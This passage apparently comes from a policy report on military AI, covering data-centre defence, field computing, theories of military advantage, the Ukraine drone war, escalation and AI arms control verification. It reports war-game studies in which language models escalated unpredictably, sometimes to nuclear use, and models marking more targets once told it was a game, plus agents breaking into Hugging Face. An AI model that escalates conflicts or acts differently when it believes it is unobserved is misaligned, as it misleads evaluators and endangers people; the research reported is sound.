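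### Dispersal, defences and moving abroad

The UAE is considering splitting a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would cover 26 square kilometres, into a network of sites around the country. The first phase, the $30 billion, one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, is under construction and would stay where it is. No single salvo could destroy a dispersed campus, but each site would need its own power connection, cooling and protection. Dispersal also slows training, because the chips constantly wait for one another's results. A signal takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through optical fibre, a thousand times as long as it takes to cross 100 metres inside a building. Dispersal slows inference much less, because each copy of a model can answer requests independently.

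Jammers and nets are the cheapest defences. But a data centre doesn't move, so a drone that can navigate without radio or satellites can find it despite jamming, and a net won't stop a cruise missile. Underground halls protect the chips, but almost all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, and the cooling equipment that removes it is hard to hide.

Air defence looks affordable next to what it protects. At Stargate's price of about $30 million a megawatt, its first 200 megawatts cost around $6 billion. An Iron Dome battery, which Israel uses against rockets and drones, costs roughly $100 million by common estimates, or under 2 percent of that. A Patriot battery with its missiles, which defends against ballistic missiles, costs around $1 billion, or 17 percent. But countries have too few Patriots even for their cities and air bases, so using one to protect a data centre may leave something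 else unprotected. Winter-Levy, a longstanding critic of building American AI centres in the Gulf, says such spending makes the economics there much more uncertain. Insurance has also become far more expensive, though work continues on more than $100 billion of projects.

Operators can keep locations secret at almost no cost. Oracle is opening more data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but its executive Cormac Watters told The National that the company doesn't want to say where they all are (*Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Secrecy may work for an ordinary building, but hardly for a campus that uses as much power as a city. It is also the opposite of what MAIM requires, since rivals who can't see a site can't tell what it is for.

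Computing work can also move abroad. Watters describes a "digital embassy", in which a provider moves a customer's protected cloud to another country but the home country's rules still apply. Banks would need their regulators' approval, and someone would have to pay for a second copy of the data. The copy must exist before an attack, because sending one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) over a 10-gigabit line takes more than nine days.

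### Computing near the front

A military can't move all its computing to a safe country, because its ships, aircraft and forward bases may lose their links to distant data centres. Dotterrer argues in his Modern War Institute article that a model that works well in Virginia is useless to a unit whose hardware can't run it. Smaller sites in the field remove the need for those links but put the computers within the enemy's reach.

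Power is a large part of the cost. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Colossus uses, the 16 H100s needed to run a trillion-weight model draw 24 kilowatts. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so they need about 150 litres a day, which one vehicle can deliver. Each of the Pentagon's planned one-megawatt mobile units could hold around 670 of these chips. By the earlier rule of thumb, those chips could process at most 11 billion tokens a day, over half of the Pentagon's peak use during the Iran war. But the unit would burn 6,000 litres of diesel a day, and its supply trucks and waste heat would help enemy drones find it. At Stargate's price per megawatt, it would be worth about $30 million.

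Each field site also holds a copy of the model's weights, which an enemy who overran the site could capture unless the crew erased or encrypted the files in time. Engineers also have to adapt each new model to the smaller hardware, which Dotterrer considers a constant burden because commercial developers release new models so quickly. An army can use smaller models in the field, which need less power and fuel and would be a smaller loss if captured, but they give poorer answers.

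## Does the military advantage go to those who own the best models?

An army that runs smaller models in the field gets poorer answers, but nobody has measured how much this hurts its performance in battle. Strategists disagree about whether owning the best models matters much. Some expect the country with the best models and the most compute to gain a decisive advantage. Others expect it to go to whichever force reorganises fastest around the technology. Still others think that cheap copies mainly help weak states, insurgents and criminals. Sceptics argue that terrain, factories and tactics still decide wars.

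### Four theories of who gains

The argument that the military advantage goes to the owner of the best models depends on new abilities arriving suddenly. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, describes two ways this could happen, without claiming that either will. One is faster science. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, and rivals might learn to find the missile submarines that several nuclear powers rely on to survive a first strike.

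More computing power can also allow deeper planning. Suppose an enemy's retreat looks like an opening but turns out to be a trap seven decisions later. A staff whose software looks six decisions ahead will miss the trap, while an opponent who can look eight ahead can set such traps at will. Improving from three decisions to five would not have helped the staff, but improving from six to seven would. A small lead in compute could therefore give no advantage for years and then a large one. Nobody knows how often real campaigns contain such traps.

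The political scientist Michael Horowitz thinks adoption matters more than invention. In his adoption-capacity theory, which Horowitz (2018) applied to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, adoption depends on how much a new way of fighting costs and how much it disrupts the organisation adopting it. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used carrier planes mostly as spotters for battleships, because battleship officers ran the navy. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as floating airfields. By the same reasoning, Project Maven was easy to accept because it saved analysts work and threatened nobody's career.

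*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) compares AI with electricity, which changed armies slowly and in many small ways. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to exploit them fully, while Britain became a leader in military electrification. Jeffrey Ding has since argued similarly that whole economies gain more from spreading a technology widely than from inventing it.

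Theories of adoption are hard to test in advance. Horowitz concedes that arguments about a military's culture can become circular, because it is often unclear whether an organisation can adopt something until it tries. Critics of his earlier work on suicide bombing argued in H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for security scholars, that he had used the age of terrorist groups to judge their flexibility when size was a better guide.

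Cronin (2020), in *Power to the People*, expects the weak to gain because drones, cyber weapons, 3D printing and AI have given ordinary people lethal means that only states used to have, and she argues that governments are failing to stop the spread. Dotterrer's Modern War Institute article supports part of this by comparing AI with the atom bomb. The physics of the bomb has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have built one because the materials are so hard to get. AI chips, by contrast, are commercial goods, and AI methods cross borders within weeks. He concludes that the United States must put models into service faster, but not that it has lost its lead.

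The sceptics' best-known theorist is Stephen Biddle. His *Military Power* (2004) explains victory mainly by force employment, meaning how troops use cover, dispersal, suppressive fire and cooperation between different arms. Soldiers who do this well can survive weapons that would destroy an exposed force. On this view, better target detection mostly harms forces that do it badly.

### What the theories predict

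The table takes each theory in its pure form, though most of its supporters would accept some of the others.

| | Major power | Middle power | Insurgent group | Criminal gang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's edge decides | The country with the most compute pulls away | Relies on an ally's models or falls behind | Loses ground to states with better models | Loses ground as defenders get the best models first |
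| Adoption decides | Gains only where it reorganises, which large forces do slowly | Can overtake larger forces, above all under threat | Gains in tasks that suit how it already works | Gains quickly, with no bureaucracy to reform |
| Cheap copies favour the weak | Keeps the best models but loses much of their value | Catches up, but faces better-armed groups | Gains reach and precision that only states had | Gains most, at little cost |
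| Terrain, industry and tactics decide | Wins if it outproduces and outfights its enemy | Depends on stocks, allies and ground | Survives through terrain, local support and foreign suppliers | No clear prediction, since the theory concerns battle |

The American air war against Iran fits three of these rows. The United States had the best models, almost nine years of practice with Maven and a far stronger air force than Iran's, so we can't tell from the 13,000 targets it struck which of these advantages mattered most.

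Even if the Pentagon's peak day took fifty times the ideal-case estimate of 80 chips, it needed only 4,000, less than 0.1 percent of the more than five million AI chips that Pruet and colleagues estimate the United States has. A country with a hundredth of America's chips could have supplied that many. Training the models took far more, but open-weight models a few months behind might have done much of the same work. The Pentagon was short of approved hardware on classified networks, which is a problem of adoption.

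The US Army trains officers in machine learning, but they then do worse in promotions than the force at large, according to Dotterrer, who went through the programme himself. The four-year course leaves them too little time for the assignments that promotion boards expect. The Royal Navy had a similar problem, in that the people who understood the new tool did not run the organisation.

Nor did a high rate of strikes settle the conflict, since fighting had resumed by September.

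### Ukraine, where both sides have the same tools

Neither Russia nor Ukraine trains frontier models, yet both have put small models on large numbers of drones. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, Ruzic (2026) argues that shortage made Russia effective. Sanctions forced its engineers to build cheaply, accept faults and correct them within weeks, while Western programmes typically take five to ten years. His main case is the Lancet attack drone, which has destroyed vehicles worth millions and by his estimate costs $30,000 to $35,000.

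Ruzic's evidence is weaker than his argument needs. The 77.7 percent hit rate he quotes for the Lancet is a Russian claim, and armies have reason to publish videos of hits and withhold those of misses. Russia has also come to rely much more on the cheaper Molniya. Ruzic compares a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 per target, with a $30,000 munition that destroys one. The 100 is an illustrative number, and the comparison leaves out both the Reaper's own missiles and the separate aircraft that finds targets for the Lancet. Even so, if only one munition in five hit, the cost per target would be $150,000, still less than the Reaper's.

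A simple model shows why such gains need not win a war. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in 1916 with two equations. If A and B are the numbers of weapons on each side, and a and b the rates at which one weapon destroys enemy weapons, then

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

If A and B are the numbers of weapons on each side and a and b are their hit rates, aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so side A wins if aA² is larger than bB². A force that quadruples its hit rate can therefore beat an opponent with almost twice as many weapons. If both sides quadruple their hit rates, the winner is the same as before, and both lose weapons four times as fast. This combat model assumes that every weapon can reach every enemy weapon, but troops prevent this by hiding and spreading out.

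The front in Ukraine looks more like the case where both sides improve. In ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, the analyst Rob Lee attributes 80 percent of casualties to drones. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* describes vehicle movement within 15 kilometres of the front as difficult to impossible. But Bolton and Nagl's *Innovation and Adaptation* reports that territory changed hands very little in the war's third year, despite the heaviest losses in Europe since 1945. Horowitz's example of the machine gun fits this pattern. The gun helped the attacker when only one side had it and produced the trenches of the First World War once both did.

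The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that developments in Ukraine amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural change in how armies fight. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that aerial drones will stay decisive for long, because defences against them are improving quickly. These views are compatible because drones can force every army to fight differently without giving any of them a lasting advantage. In that case, production and manpower matter as much as they did before.

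### What middle powers can do

Späth, whose analysis for the Austrian institute was a joint project with Austria's defence ministry, thinks the United States and China are in one contest and everyone else is in another. In the first, the disadvantage of coming second grows over time. States in the second can get good enough AI without training a frontier model, so they compete over the terms of their dependence on others, which he calls "managed dependency". He thinks most states misjudge this and pursue frontier AI that is beyond their reach.

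Späth's advice to other states is better supported than his claim about the two great powers. He reports that the leading models have roughly the same general abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a race that only the first can win. His claim would require a sudden jump of the kind Pruet and colleagues describe, and nobody has shown that one is coming. He also cites an estimate that China has about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, yet its best models are only months behind.

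A government's bargaining power depends on how many sellers there are. Several companies rent out computing power, so a buyer can use competing offers to get better terms. Only ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a state that needs them must accept ASML's terms or go without. A middle power could use a commercial model for routine staff work, an open-weight model on its own servers for war plans, and small detectors trained on its own pictures for weapons. If a supplier or Washington then cut it off, it would lose only the commercial model.

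Data can be worth as much as chips in this bargaining. Ukraine has given over 100 allied defence companies access to more than two million hours of combat drone footage. Israel had no frontier model when it began using Habsora, yet Späth cites a rise from 50 targets a year to about 100 a day. That is about 730 times as many targets, but the figure doesn't measure how many were correctly identified, and Israel needed American bombs to strike them.

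Rising defence budgets give middle powers another opening. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, divides the competition into building the most advanced models, spreading AI through the economy and finding uses for it. She thinks smaller countries are better placed in the last two. EU members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double the figure a decade earlier, and venture investment in AI with both civilian and military uses grew by around 80 percent in a year. As precedents she cites South Korea, Israel and Silicon Valley, which grew on Cold War contracts. One index ranks Israel's AI industry seventh in the world, although its economy ranks 29th.

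Europe is also far behind the United States in investment. American defence technology still receives about three times as much as that of all the European NATO members combined. The EU has committed €20 billion to large AI computing centres over several years, while the biggest American technology companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025 alone. Bego calls her scenarios speculative and does not assess how well AI works in battle, so her paper is evidence about industry rather than military strength. She also warns that allies may find it harder to work together if each country builds its own incompatible systems.

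Horowitz expected military AI to appeal most to rich countries with few soldiers, such as Australia, Canada and Israel, because they can replace people with machines. Ukraine, which is short of soldiers but not rich, has gone furthest in doing this. In April 2026 its army took a Russian position using only unmanned vehicles, which Späth describes as a first in military history. This is only one case, and people still operated and repaired the machines.

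### Insurgents and gangs

Insurgents have so far gained more from cheap drones and missiles than from models. The Houthis can hit Riyadh, which fits Cronin's argument, but mostly because Iran has supplied them with weapons and training for more than a decade. Only one rocket launch is known to have followed work with Claude, and it apparently failed.

Criminals offer the strongest evidence that cheap copies can offset the advantage of owning the best models. The gangs that used ARTEX mostly ran free Chinese models and broke into organisations that had neglected basic protections. This evidence fits the adoption theory just as well, since a gang can change its methods quickly and without anyone's approval. Leaders do have an edge here, because selected defenders get the strongest hacking models first, but it lasts only until open-weight models catch up.

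### The security dilemma

When a state arms to feel safer, its rivals feel less safe, and if they arm in reply, all of them may end up worse off. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is most dangerous when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Software makes them very hard to tell apart: the same model can plan a relief convoy or an invasion, and a program that finds flaws in a power grid can help repair the grid or shut it down.

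In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a handful. Photographs cannot show how capable a rival's AI models are. Pruet and colleagues write that AI might make important military discoveries inside a data centre, with almost nothing for outsiders to see. They propose measuring how much a country's chips can produce and how quickly its government could take them over in an emergency. These measures would show capacity, but a rival would still have to guess what the models could do.

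Uncertainty matters because it can make a preventive attack look sensible. Suppose a state that is behind fears a loss L if its rival gains a decisive advantage, puts the probability of that at p, and thinks an attack has a chance q of preventing it. If the resulting war would cost C, attacking pays only when

p × q × L > C

If L is 100, C is 30 and q is one half, the state should attack only if p is above 60 percent. If AI improves gradually, so that the loss from falling behind, L, is only 20, the state should never attack. Pruet and colleagues draw essentially the same distinction between gradual and abrupt progress. Spies could narrow down p for missiles by counting them, but for models one analyst might put p at 30 percent and another at 70 on the same intelligence. With L at 100, only the second would recommend war.

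Some features of software reduce the danger. Models spread quickly, so a rival's lead will probably be short and give other states less to fear. Defenders can use AI to find and repair weaknesses without threatening anyone. But a secret flaw in an enemy's network loses its value once the enemy repairs it, which gives an attacker a reason to use it early.

The security officials and experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide and make war look cheap. If one side's software can recommend a strike within seconds, the other side's leaders may feel that they can't wait for a committee. Ministers could still insist on waiting, but only if they believed their forces would survive the delay.

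### What war games have found

In a war game RAND published in 2020, players faced a future crisis in East Asia with forces that relied heavily on autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight fictional countries, each run by a copy of the same language model. On each of 14 days, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used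 nuclear weapons.

Those models date from 2023, but newer ones were no less prone to escalate. Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported in February 2026 that three recent models had played one another in 21 nuclear crises, and that a tactical nuclear weapon was used in 95 percent of the games. More reassuringly, Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a crisis between the United States and China, and found that models' choices broadly resembled the experts', though the models could be more aggressive.

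No country is known to let a language model decide on war, so these results apply mainly to the advice a hurried staff might get from one. The models may also have behaved as they did because they recognised that they were in a game. In the Vals AI tests, some commercial models marked far more targets once the researchers mentioned a video game.

### Who gains from calling it an arms race

The phrase "arms race" suggests that both sides have to speed up, and some scholars think using it helps cause the race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that such talk could push developers to cut corners on safety. Paul Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was too small for the term to be accurate, though he took the security dilemma seriously. China's military AI contracts in 2020, estimated at $1.6 billion, were about 1 percent of its official defence budget, which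 supports his argument for that period. American spending on military AI has grown a great deal since.

Many of those who talk about an AI race also profit from the idea. Bego describes a trend towards "patriotic tech", in which AI companies present their products as serving national goals while seeking government contracts. She adds that if investors lose patience with the cost of data centres, governments could come under pressure to keep them funded on strategic grounds. Hegseth cited the need for speed to justify accepting imperfectly aligned models. Anthropic used its weapons tests to argue for protecting the democracies' lead in chips, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued for the opposite policy, claiming that selling more chips to China would serve American interests.

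Washington restricts chips and Beijing restricts the materials for making them, so the two governments do behave like rivals, even if those who describe AI as a race have an interest in doing so. That description does more harm in countries that can't win such a race. Renting the chips for one final training run the size of Grok 4's would cost $520 million to $1 billion, enough to buy between one and two million drones with built-in guidance at $500 each.

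## Can arms control work for software that can be copied?

Governments that don't expect to win an arms race can try to agree on limits instead. Some agreements limit possession, by banning a weapon or capping how many each state may hold, while others limit only how states may use it. Enforcing a limit on possession requires a definition of the weapon, a count of what each side has, inspections to check the count and a penalty for cheating. All four are difficult for software and somewhat easier for the chips it runs on.

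### Definition, count, inspection and penalty

Diplomats have come closest to a definition for autonomous weapons. A group of government experts in Geneva, the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), has worked on one for years. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The Russian V2U probably fits this description, but a Ukrainian drone that steers itself into a car its pilot has chosen does not. Because the description depends on what a weapon can do, a manufacturer could make the Ukrainian drone fit it by adding target selection in a software update, without any visible change to the drone.

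There is no agreed definition of a weaponized AI model. Governments have used training compute as a stand-in, which Gupta and Reddie reject. They would count a system as weaponized if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain an advantage in conflict, or if it is immediately capable of such effects. They would measure that capability with regularly updated tests. This definition covers a tank detector on a drone. It also covers one of their own examples, a system that can write exploits for unknown software flaws, whatever its developer intends. GPT-6 Astra would then count as weaponized even when a company uses it to repair its own browser.

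Missiles are easier to count than copies of software. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 looked alike from outside, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 and not the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Two drones that differ only in a file on their onboard computers emit nothing that would tell them apart. Inspectors could recognise a known model by a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, but changing a single weight in the model changes the code.

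Inspecting a model is hard even if its owner cooperates. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can repeat. Fujimoto and Benz note that nobody has a comparable way to show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm, and that research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. An owner would also hesitate to give a foreign inspector access to the weights, because anyone with access can copy them.

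Other governments could punish a state that cheats by refusing to sell it chips. This would hurt more each year as the state's hardware aged, but any model it had trained in secret would keep working. The treaty would also not bind an armed group that had downloaded a model, since the group would not have signed it.

### What carries over from older agreements

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, take nuclear arms control as their model because it is the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on limits they could check. They want AI researchers to take a leading role in developing equivalent methods for AI. They accept three differences between nuclear weapons and AI that Henry Kissinger and a co-author had pointed out. Private companies drive AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. AI is digital, and people in small laboratories can advance it.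 It changes so fast that an agreement could be out of date before negotiators finish it. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for formal limits, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information and cooperate to reduce risk without giving anything up.

The nuclear arms control practice that transfers best to AI is monitoring the bottleneck in production. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that a state can assemble a bomb in a small laboratory, so monitors concentrate on making the uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants or produces detectable emissions. Training a frontier model is a similar bottleneck, but a trained model can be copied, so a cheater has to avoid detection only once.

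Nuclear inspections have failed too. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991 because they concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and governments agreed on broader inspection powers only afterwards. The limits themselves have since weakened. The treaty that banned the SS-20 ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it, and New START, which capped American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. A review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

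The ban on chemical weapons may be a better guide to software, because its negotiators had to accommodate a huge civilian industry. The 1993 convention covers any toxic chemical unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A chemical inspector may therefore suspect a factory that has far more of an ingredient than its products need. Negotiators could also base a rule about models on purpose, but limits on quantity would not help, because one copy of a model is as useful as a thousand. Purpose is hard to police even with inspectors. International investigators concluded that Syria's air force had dropped chlorine, a common industrial chemical, years after Syria joined the convention.

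The 1997 landmine treaty has no permanent inspection body. Members report on their stocks and destroy them, and campaigners shame those who use mines. More than 160 states joined, but not the United States, Russia or China. Public shame could also work against weapons that hunt people, but violations would be harder to spot, because anyone can recognise a mine but nobody can see whether a drone is autonomous. States that feel threatened may also leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, withdrew from the treaty over the winter of 2025–26.

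Export-control agreements already cover some software. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 states that coordinate their export rules, added hacking software to their control list. Security researchers protested that the wording also covered tools and reports they needed to fix flaws, and the members narrowed it in 2017. The members also exempt software in the public domain, which would probably include any open-weight model.

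### Checking limits through computing power

Most proposals for verifying limits on models begin with chips. Factories would report every advanced chip they made, and a register would track each one from owner to owner. Governments would declare large training runs. Inspectors would visit data centres and check the chips, cabling and electricity use against the owner's declaration.

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way in 2023 for inspectors to detect undeclared training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was processing. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce training records that account for the fingerprints. Inspectors could then rerun parts of the training to check that the records were genuine. Ordinary AI chips do not store tamper-proof fingerprints, so manufacturers would have to add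 this ability.

If a secret run used a share f of a country's chips and inspectors checked n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table applies this to a country with two million H100-equivalents, roughly Epoch AI's figure for China at the end of 2025. It assumes 100-day runs, honest records and the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Colossus uses.

| Secret run | Chips used | Power | Chips to check for a 95% chance |
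|---|---|---|---|
| Size of Grok 4's | 145,000 | 220 megawatts | 40 |
| EU threshold (10²⁵ operations) | 2,900 | 4.4 megawatts | 2,100 |
| GPT-4's 2023 performance, with later methods | 230 | 0.35 megawatts | 26,000 |

Inspectors would easily find the largest training run, and satellites would probably have already found the building that houses it. Finding the smallest run would take a vast inspection effort, and that run could fit in an ordinary office building. No inspection system could catch the training of a detector that takes one chip 20 minutes.

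The calculation also assumes that the register is complete, but smuggled chips would not be on it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China. In one cluster, those chips could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three weeks. The cluster would draw about a gigawatt, which is hard to hide, but its owner could spread the chips over many sites and accept slower training. Counting serial numbers wouldn't be enough either, because smugglers have used hair dryers to move labels.

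A fixed limit on the computing power used for training would also become less restrictive over time. If algorithms continue to improve by a factor of three a year, a training run of 10²⁶ operations two years from now would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁶ today, which is more than was used to train Grok 4. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time the countries that had not yet reached it would have reason to object.

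Inference is harder to monitor than training. Inspectors could often tell the two apart by the traffic between chips, which is much heavier in training. This is becoming less reliable, because developers now do part of their training by having a model generate many answers, which is itself inference, and learn from the best ones. Inspectors who recognised inference would still not know whether it served a hospital or a targeting cell. Even the Pentagon's peak use in the Iran war would hardly have stood out in a large commercial data centre. Limits on training would also not affect models that developers have already released.

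### Geneva and the votes in New York

A limit on use avoids many of these problems because it applies to what an army does, not how many copies it has. In a 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), states agreed not to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people, but they kept lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. The CCW's 128 member states are now discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva.

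The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding rules of this type. Its proposed rules would ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, ban weapons designed or used to attack people directly, and restrict the rest. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the CCW's review conference in November 2026 open negotiations on rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

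The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a weaker result. Experts will "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the way to a binding treaty was still open. ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. The experts can build on a set of elements for an instrument that they had agreed on by September, though they had not settled its legal status, according to a United Nations transcript.

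The CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal. Russia led the opposition, and its procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that Russia also wanted to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the conference. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument. Diplomats still saw the American delegates as looking for a compromise, whereas they accused the Russians of bad faith, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which draws on The Guardian's reporting.

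Some opponents of new rules on autonomous weapons say the existing laws of war are enough. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV, gives a simpler motive for the opposition, that the leading developers want fewer restrictions. Supporters say these weapons raise new problems, such as who is responsible when a machine picks the wrong target. They want to act before the weapons become too common to regulate.

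Antena 3 reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet it lists European and NATO states, including Ukraine, among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Some governments may be willing to discuss a protocol without committing to it. China says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", a position that a French researcher quoted by Excélsior calls calculated ambiguity.

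The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on these weapons every year since 2023. Vote counts are reported in CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, in Excélsior, and in two reports by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

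| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The majority has hardly changed in size, but it now votes for stronger action. In 2025 states asked the Geneva experts to complete the elements of an instrument, and in 2026 they called for negotiations. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 text by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The United States did not oppose the resolution or abstain in 2023, but in 2026 it voted against, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained both times.

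Only about 100 states pressed in Geneva for binding rules soon, which suggests that many of the 163 are less committed than their votes imply. The committed states could write a treaty elsewhere, as other states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel probably would not join, but the treaty could still influence the many countries that buy drones from abroad, especially if it also banned sales.

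### Summits and the US–China dialogue

Support for the voluntary declarations made at summits on responsible military AI has also fallen. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, some 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. The United States issued its own political declaration that year, which more than 50 states have joined. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action", without China. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final text, without the United States or China. None of these documents provides for inspections.

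Washington and Beijing have been dealing with each other directly. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and, according to the White House, to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

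A channel like this could be useful even without limits on models. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had hit a Chinese state company instead, Beijing might well have taken it for a deliberate American attack, and a quick, credible explanation could have prevented retaliation. The American and Soviet navies made a comparable agreement in 1972 to avoid dangerous incidents at sea, which did not require either side to give up ships.

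Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports both statements. The two aren't equivalent, since a drone that attacked a truck without human involvement would breach the first but probably not the second. Xi spoke more generally, saying the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

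The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He can hold both positions because a promise between two presidents needs no international body to check it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

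The promise has a narrower precedent from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, 118 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee backed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and nine opposed it, including Russia, France and Israel, according to the United Nations. Nuclear use is the easiest case for such a rule, since few states have the weapons and their leaders already want to make the decision themselves.

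For ordinary strikes, an army could comply with a rule requiring human approval by having an officer approve each target without looking at it, and some of Lavender's operators reportedly came close to that. A useful rule would therefore have to specify what the officer must know and how much time they must have.

Investigators can sometimes check after the fact whether an army kept to a limit on use. Some recovered V2U drones, for example, had no modem, which is good evidence that no operator could have intervened in flight. For decision-support systems, the evidence would be in logs of what the software recommended, who approved it and how quickly. Armies now choose what to disclose, but an agreement could require them to keep such logs and show them to an outside investigator after a strike on civilians.
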